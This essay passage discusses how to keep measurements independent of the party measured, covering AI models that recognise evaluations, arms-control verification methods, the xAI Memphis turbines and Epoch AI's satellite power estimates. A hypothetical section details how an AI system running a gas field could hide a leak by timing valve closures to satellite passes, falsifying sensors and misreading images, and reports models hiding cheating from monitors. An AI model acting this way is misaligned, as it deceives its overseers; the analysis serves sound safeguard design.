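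OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction when two of its researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Their beliefs about what the test measured mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time when they guessed the aim correctly, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately.

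The direction of the error is therefore uncertain. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed traps in real software projects and gave models goals that conflicted with their instructions. Recognising the test usually suppressed misbehaviour, but some models misbehaved anyway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in its test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. It was much less useful for predicting how often a model would ignore a warning.

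Anthropic has tried to look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the company's audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, and a bias cannot be corrected if its size and direction are unknown.

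Continuous physical measurement avoids part of this problem. A gas field that sells gas to real customers doesn't look like a simulation. But an AI system that runs the field might still recognise an inspector's visit or know when a satellite will pass.

### An AI system in charge of a gas field

Suppose an AI system runs a field that actually leaks 12 tonnes of methane an hour, and its reward increases as measured emissions fall. Sensors at the site measure continuously, and a satellite passes at 1:30 every afternoon. One section, which would be expensive to repair, leaks 10 of the 12 tonnes.

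If the system controls only the valves, it could shut the leaky section permanently, which would be a real improvement but would lose sales. It could also shut it for an hour around each satellite pass, so that the satellite measures 2 tonnes. This would show in the site sensors' daily average, which would be (23 × 12 + 1 × 2) / 24, or about 11.6 tonnes. The buyer's own meter might also show a dip in deliveries at the same time each afternoon, unless gas stored in the pipes smoothed it out.

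The owner could also compare the gas that leaves the wells with the gas that the buyer receives. If the wells produce 500 tonnes an hour and 488 arrive, 12 are missing. But if each meter has a standard error of 1 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 tonnes, so the missing gas is only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging repeated readings would not remove a constant bias in the meters.

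If the system also controls the site sensors, it can make them report 2 tonnes all day. The satellite, which the system has not tampered with, still measures 2 tonnes at 1:30, so two apparently separate instruments agree although the true average is 11.6 tonnes. If the production meters count as site sensors, the system can also lower their readings by 12 tonnes, so the missing gas does not show up in the accounts. The buyer's meter cannot reveal this because it records only the gas that arrived.

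The plume is still in the air for the other 23 hours. An aircraft flying over in the morning would find about 12 tonnes, compared with the reported 2. If a single flight has a standard error of 4 tonnes, that gap is 2.5 standard errors, and after four flights on different mornings it would be 5. A satellite passing at another hour or a crew with an infrared camera could also find the leak.

Finally, suppose the satellite's owner uses the same AI system to turn its images into emission estimates. The system could then hide a leak without shutting any valves, by dismissing the plume as bright rock or attributing it to a neighbour's cattle. The raw image would still record how the methane dimmed the sunlight, so anyone with a copy could find the leak using the standard physical formula, even years later. But the leak may go undetected indefinitely if nobody checks the image.

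| What the system controls | What the owner sees | Evidence of the leak that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Valves | 2 tonnes from the satellite, 11.6 from the site sensors | Site sensors, flights, weakly the gas accounts |
| Valves and site sensors | 2 tonnes from both | Flights and satellites at other hours, a crew with a camera |
| Valves, site sensors and the satellite's model | 2 tonnes from both | Raw images, flights and crews, if other people or software interpret them |

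An aircraft company that used the same system could miss the leak too. The gas would still be in the atmosphere, but it would soon be too spread out to trace. A leak of 12 tonnes an hour adds up to about 105,000 tonnes a year, or 0.03 per cent of the world's emissions from human activity, which is too little to show up in a worldwide average.

### How much protection physical traces give

The strongest reason to think that physical traces make deception by an AI system harder is that many separate measurements could expose it. A system may be able to falsify an emissions report by altering one file. To hide a leak from everybody, it would have to make sensors, images, flights and deliveries agree with one another, including measurements that nobody has planned yet. If five independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the leak, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.5⁵, or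 about 3 per cent.

The calculation changes if one fault can disable all the checks. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that every instrument relies on software that the system can reach. The chance of escape is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22 per cent, and adding a hundred more instruments with the same software would never bring it below 20 per cent. Such a fault is plausible because one program can be copied to millions of devices, as Volkswagen's was. A capable AI system would also need to falsify readings only from the few instruments that people look at.

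Researchers have observed models altering how software scores or times their work, trying to get past the boundaries of a test, and behaving differently when told about a test. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol also included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. All of these cases took place inside computer systems, and none involved a gas sensor, a satellite or a meter in the field. It remains a conjecture that one system could falsify readings from several separately run physical instruments for a long time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who, acting in place of an AI model, fooled a company's monitors with modest effort, but concludes that this would be very hard for current models.

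The absence of known cases is weak evidence that AI systems have not corrupted such measurements, as it is for tampering by people. In 2025, METR found the cheating easy to spot because models openly described it. It warned that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them could teach them to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Suppose a monitor flags 12 per cent of one model's runs and 2 per cent of its successor's. The successor may cheat a sixth as often, or it may cheat just as often and hide five cases out of six. METR considers it impossible to rule out the second explanation with an ordinary pre-release test, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

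## Ways to keep a measurement independent

If cheats learn to hide from whatever monitor catches them, an outsider needs safeguards that work even when the cheats know about them. Nuclear-armed states have the longest experience with this problem. Since the 1970s, they have checked each other's weapons on the assumption that the other side would cheat if it could do so safely.

### A promise not to interfere

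The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Each side checked the other mainly with its own satellites and other remote instruments, which the treaty called "national technical means". In Article XII (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments, provided that these operated within international law, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Under these terms, the Soviet Union could not, for example, blind an American satellite with a laser or cover a radar site to hide it.

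The ban on interference protects independent control of the instrument, and the ban on concealment protects the physical trace before it reaches the instrument. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting the precedent for accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it.

The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices. The Interim Agreement, a companion deal on offensive missiles, contained the same promises and the same exception, according to the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so. A new roof was harder to judge, because it might be there to hide the work or to protect it from the weather. The two governments took ambiguous cases to a joint commission, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative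 explains, but the commission could not overrule either of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, which dates from the negotiations for the next treaty, cites indications that the Soviets were developing ways to hinder American monitoring. Heritage was a critic of these agreements, so its account is weak evidence that the Soviets broke the ban.

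Such a promise takes little effort to keep, and both sides risked losing the use of their satellites if it collapsed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A gas company has no satellites for its regulator to blind, so lawmakers would have to impose the duty. They could, for example, require any company that encloses a flare to fit a meter that outsiders can read.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

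Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an object in a crate is a real warhead. Future treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner, called the host, dismantles it and counts it as a reduction. Otherwise, the host could hand over a fake and keep the weapon. A detailed radiation measurement would expose most fakes, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The host will worry that an instrument built by the inspectors stores those secrets, and the inspectors will worry that one built by the host passes any object.

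Specialists call the host's check of the equipment "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication". In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that certification is also a good opportunity for tampering. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty signed in 2010, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it or copies of it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. If this cautious assumption is right, a seal mainly protects against opponents with less time and money than a state.

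In nuclear disarmament inspections, an information barrier is a layer of electronics or software that shows the inspectors only "pass" or "fail". It protects the host's secrets, but the inspectors then have to trust the barrier. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes this as moving the problem to the software and electronics, which could contain hidden functions.

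*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrates key parts of a different solution, a protocol proposed by Glaser, Barak and Goldston that never records the secret. The host preloads each radiation detector with a hidden number of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total, such as 1,000. If a genuine warhead would add 600 counts to a particular detector, the host preloads 400. Inspectors therefore learn nothing about a genuine warhead's design, while a fake that adds only 450 counts leaves that detector at 850.

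A dishonest host could preload 550 counts so that the fake passes inspection. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it on the reference warhead, where it would show 1,150. After five rounds the chance of escaping detection is about 3 per cent. Cheating can also expose design information that the honest procedure hides, which gives the host another reason not to try.

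The inspectors could also use electronics simple enough to examine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier that uses analogue circuits because nobody can yet fully inspect a modern digital chip, whose parts are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. In tests, the system reliably distinguished a depleted-uranium hoax from an item of highly enriched uranium.

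Vavrek and colleagues tried instead to test a complete instrument, including its hardware, firmware and software. Before handing it to the host, the inspectors run it through a secret list of random settings, such as different voltages and measuring times, in front of a known radioactive source. When they get it back, they repeat the list and compare the results. Radioactive decay is random, so the two runs never match exactly. For each setting, they calculate

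χ²/ν = (1/J) · Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ),

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels. The result is about 1 if nothing has changed. A channel with 1,000 counts before and 1,100 after contributes 10,000 / 2,100, or almost 5.

In one of two staged attacks, hidden code duplicated 10 per cent of the gamma-ray counts, but only when the instrument's clock showed the hours of the inspection. A warhead missing a tenth of its gamma-emitting material would then pass. The code works much like a defeat device. Checking the main program's file would not reveal it, because it changed a library that the program uses. Inspectors can include the clock time among their secret settings. The test detected both attacks.

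The method fails if the host learns the list or if someone tampered with the instrument before the inspectors' first run. It can also raise false alarms. If each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a list of 100 settings has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem in arms control.

### Random checks

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that comparing warheads with a reference is reliable only if the reference is genuine. The host could supply a fake reference to match its fake warheads. The 2017 paper on resonant phenomena therefore suggests that inspectors take a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely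 to put fake warheads on them. Inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them.

Random timing makes observation unpredictable, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Zou's study of American air monitors found that people exploit a published schedule, but it did not test a random one. If a factory breaks the rules on one day in five, six random visits have a 74 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it breaks them on one day in a hundred, the chance falls to 6 per cent, and it would take about 230 visits to reach 90 per cent.

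Random checks detect frequent violations well but often miss rare ones, however serious. They cost more than scheduled visits because crews must be ready at short notice and most visits find nothing. They fail when the measured party learns the date, for example from an inspector's visa application.

### Known inputs and stored signals

Testing an instrument on a known input protects the independence of its calibration. Blind releases of metered gas provide the strongest evidence of that independence, but they require a crew and cover few conditions. Under New START, inspectors checked their neutron detectors against a radioactive source. This showed that the detectors could count neutrons, but the counter's software received little or no anti-tamper testing.

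The labels used to train a model also need to be independent of the measured party, since the model will reproduce any exaggeration in them. Analysts who exclude that party's figures lose the training examples that are easiest to get. They can also use those figures without knowing it, for example if a supposedly independent database has copied its numbers from company reports.

Storing raw signals protects against control over the processing, because somebody else can repeat the analysis. The A-Lab's critics found serious problems even though they were working from patterns reconstructed from published graphs. An instrument's owner can also publish a hash of each file on the day of the measurement. A hash is a short string calculated from the file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the hash, so later tampering can be detected. But a hash doesn't help if the signal was false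 from the start, as when officials in Xi'an put gauze in the air samplers.

Keeping the raw signal lets inspectors reanalyse it years later with better software. Storage is usually cheap, but secrecy can rule this safeguard out. An information barrier is designed to keep the raw signal from the inspectors, so they have to rely much more heavily on authentication of the measuring equipment.

### Who owns the instrument and who pays

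Separate ownership and funding help keep a measurer's interests independent of the party being measured. The experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. The contracts that Chinese cities gave to the firms running their air monitors suggest that a rule about who pays for the measurement should also cover the measurer's other business.

As an alternative to public funding, a campaign group that wants a high reading and a company that wants a low one can both measure the same site, provided that each publishes its method and data. Matching results are more credible than either would be alone, because the two parties have opposing interests. Two measurements cost twice as much as one and may be impossible to reconcile.

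### Gas turbines in Memphis

In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The turbines had no air permits and supplied electricity to the site, which Elon Musk's company xAI used to power its chatbot, Grok. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, had talked to xAI, according to the local television station WREG. Kerr (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, quotes him as then telling a public forum, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." He said the others were in storage on the site. The company had applied for a permit for 15.

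Days later, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over again with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to its *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

An ordinary photograph can show how many turbines are on a site but not which are running, whereas a thermal camera can distinguish a hot turbine from a cold one without precise calibration. The company did not control the camera or the aircraft. But the flight recorded only one moment, and a turbine stays hot for some time after it stops, so some of the hot turbines could already have been shut down. The company could also have started 18 more turbines between the mayor's statement and the flight. Neither possibility is likely to explain so large a difference, and the pages of press coverage include no such explanation from xAI.

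xAI, the mayor and the county health department did not return Kerr's requests for comment, and xAI did not answer ProPublica's questions about the number of turbines. The only replies were about the law. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's environmental consultant as saying that temporary sources needed no permit for up to 364 days. The health department disputed SELC's claim that the turbines were illegal, and in July it approved a permit for 15 turbines.

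SELC opposed the project and later represented the civil rights organisation NAACP in a lawsuit against xAI, so it was not disinterested, and evidence from another source is useful. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that the newsroom flew its own thermal drone over xAI's second turbine site, in Southaven, Mississippi, in January 2026. Several experts examined the images, which showed 15 unpermitted turbines running, and public records showed that 18 of the 27 turbines on site had been in use since at least November. Floodlight also has a viewpoint, as it describes its mission as investigating "the powers stalling climate action", but the public records do not depend on that viewpoint.

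Even the number of turbines in Southaven was hard to establish. The groups suing xAI believed there were 33 in April 2026, the state regulator put the number at 46, and Cleanview, a data firm, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI was still adding turbines, and the regulator counted only temporary mobile ones, so the figures may cover different dates and types of turbine.

The regulator did not deny that unpermitted turbines were running. It said they complied with state rules because they were temporary and mobile, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the company's similar argument on 30 October 2026 and let the lawsuit proceed. The thermal images could help show which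 turbines were running, but only a court could decide whether they needed permits.

### Estimating a data centre's power from space

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so its cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this to estimate the power of AI data centres from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

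IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is what the computers and their network use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, and peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others. If a site has 100 cooling units of 2.2 megawatts each and a cooling overhead of 1.1, its IT power is 200 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.4, its total power is 280 megawatts.

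At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212. Product specifications suggest that its estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, although where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same figures, so the model would probably be less accurate on a new site. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 megawatts would then usually mean a true value between 71 and 140, which is hard to reconcile with the "surprisingly narrow" margins that Epoch AI claimed when it introduced the project.

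Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and it noticed only because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, so the method does not work on them. Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site could use, which may be more than it actually uses.

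Epoch AI compares several sources where possible. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources, including company statements and estimates based on cooling and chips, gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI replied two days later that the site lacked the cooling to run its 550,000 processors at full power, even in winter. It put the cooling at about 350 megawatts, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). Even twice that capacity could not have cooled a gigawatt of computing. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports a separate estimate, based on aerial photographs and other information, that the site had 0.4 gigawatts of generating capacity in January.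 Because generators and cooling units are different equipment with different limits, the second estimate is useful support for the first, although both could miss equipment under a roof.

Epoch AI's later figures for the site are less independent than they look, because *Colossus 2* (2026) matches the stages of construction to the computing power listed in a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The filing appears to count only the power of the servers. Multiplying server power by 1.14, as Epoch AI's method does to allow for other IT equipment, reproduces its published estimates.

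| Stage | Server power from the filing, cumulative (MW) | Multiplied by 1.14 | Epoch AI's IT power (MW) | What the images suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 | 239 | 239 | Chillers for about 200 MW in September |
| April 2026 | 430 | 490 | 490 | Cooling consistent with the estimate |
| June 2026 | 830 | 946 | 946 | Cooling for about 850 MW |

The published estimates are therefore mostly the company's own figures, which Epoch AI checked against satellite images. The check is still useful because a large exaggeration would have shown up as missing cooling units. The filing, in which false statements can carry legal penalties, also supports the criticism of Musk's post. By Epoch AI's dating, the company had only the first 210 megawatts of servers running in January.

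A company that wanted to exaggerate its capacity would have to buy cooling units it did not need. It could hide capacity, for example under a future treaty that limited computing power, by putting the units indoors or building a secret site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing capacity. Such a treaty would therefore need a ban on concealment like the one in the ABM Treaty.

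Outsiders can also check Epoch AI's work because its method is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts this method with a rival model from SemiAnalysis, which sells its estimates to companies. It adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so a second team might count the cooling units differently.

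### When AI systems do the reprocessing

Epoch AI uses AI tools to find and search permit records, and some companies that sell such tools also run or rent the data centres it measures. According to ITC.ua, when asked about Colossus 2, Grok acknowledged that the launch might be happening in phases and mentioned reports of unpermitted turbines. The answer did not favour Grok's maker, but it repeated press reports and so added no independent evidence.

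Safeguards on the signal still work when an AI system interprets it, but they no longer protect the final estimate by themselves.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects | Main cost | If an AI system processes the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on interference and concealment | Independent control | Proving intent | Protects the signal only |
| Random timing | Unpredictable observation | Visits that find nothing | Works if the system cannot learn the schedule |
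| Different physics | Unlinked errors | A second instrument | Fails if one model interprets both |
| Seals and authentication | Independent control | Long equipment checks | Protects the file, but the model needs its own tests |
| Stored raw signals | Independent control | Storage and loss of secrecy | Works if somebody uses a different method |
| Known inputs | Independent calibration | Crews and test material | Works if the model cannot recognise the test |
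| Separate labels | Independent calibration | Fewer training examples | Needed for every model in the chain |
| Separate ownership and funding | Independent interest | Public money or a second measurer | Must include the model's supplier |

Vavrek's secret inputs should be easier to use on a model than on a radiation detector. A fixed model can be set up to give exactly the same output for the same image, so a regulator could store the answers to a secret set of images and repeat the test each month. Any difference would show that somebody had changed the model, but the test would not detect a fault that was there from the start.

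To look for such a fault, the regulator could add simulated methane plumes to real images of the gas field and see whether the model finds them. A model that misses half of the plumes at one company's field would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding all ten in a test there, but it would probably pass a test at other companies' fields. It could also pass at that company's field if it could distinguish simulated plumes from real ones, as some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Metered releases near the field would avoid this problem, but they cost more and the company might notice the crew.

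A regulator could also have people analyse a random sample of the stored images using the standard physical formula. With one usable image a day, a 5 per cent sample is about 18 images a year. If a large leak is visible in every image and the model has been failing to report it, analysing the first sampled image will reveal it. If the leak is visible in only 2 per cent of the images, the sample has about a 30 per cent chance of including one of them.
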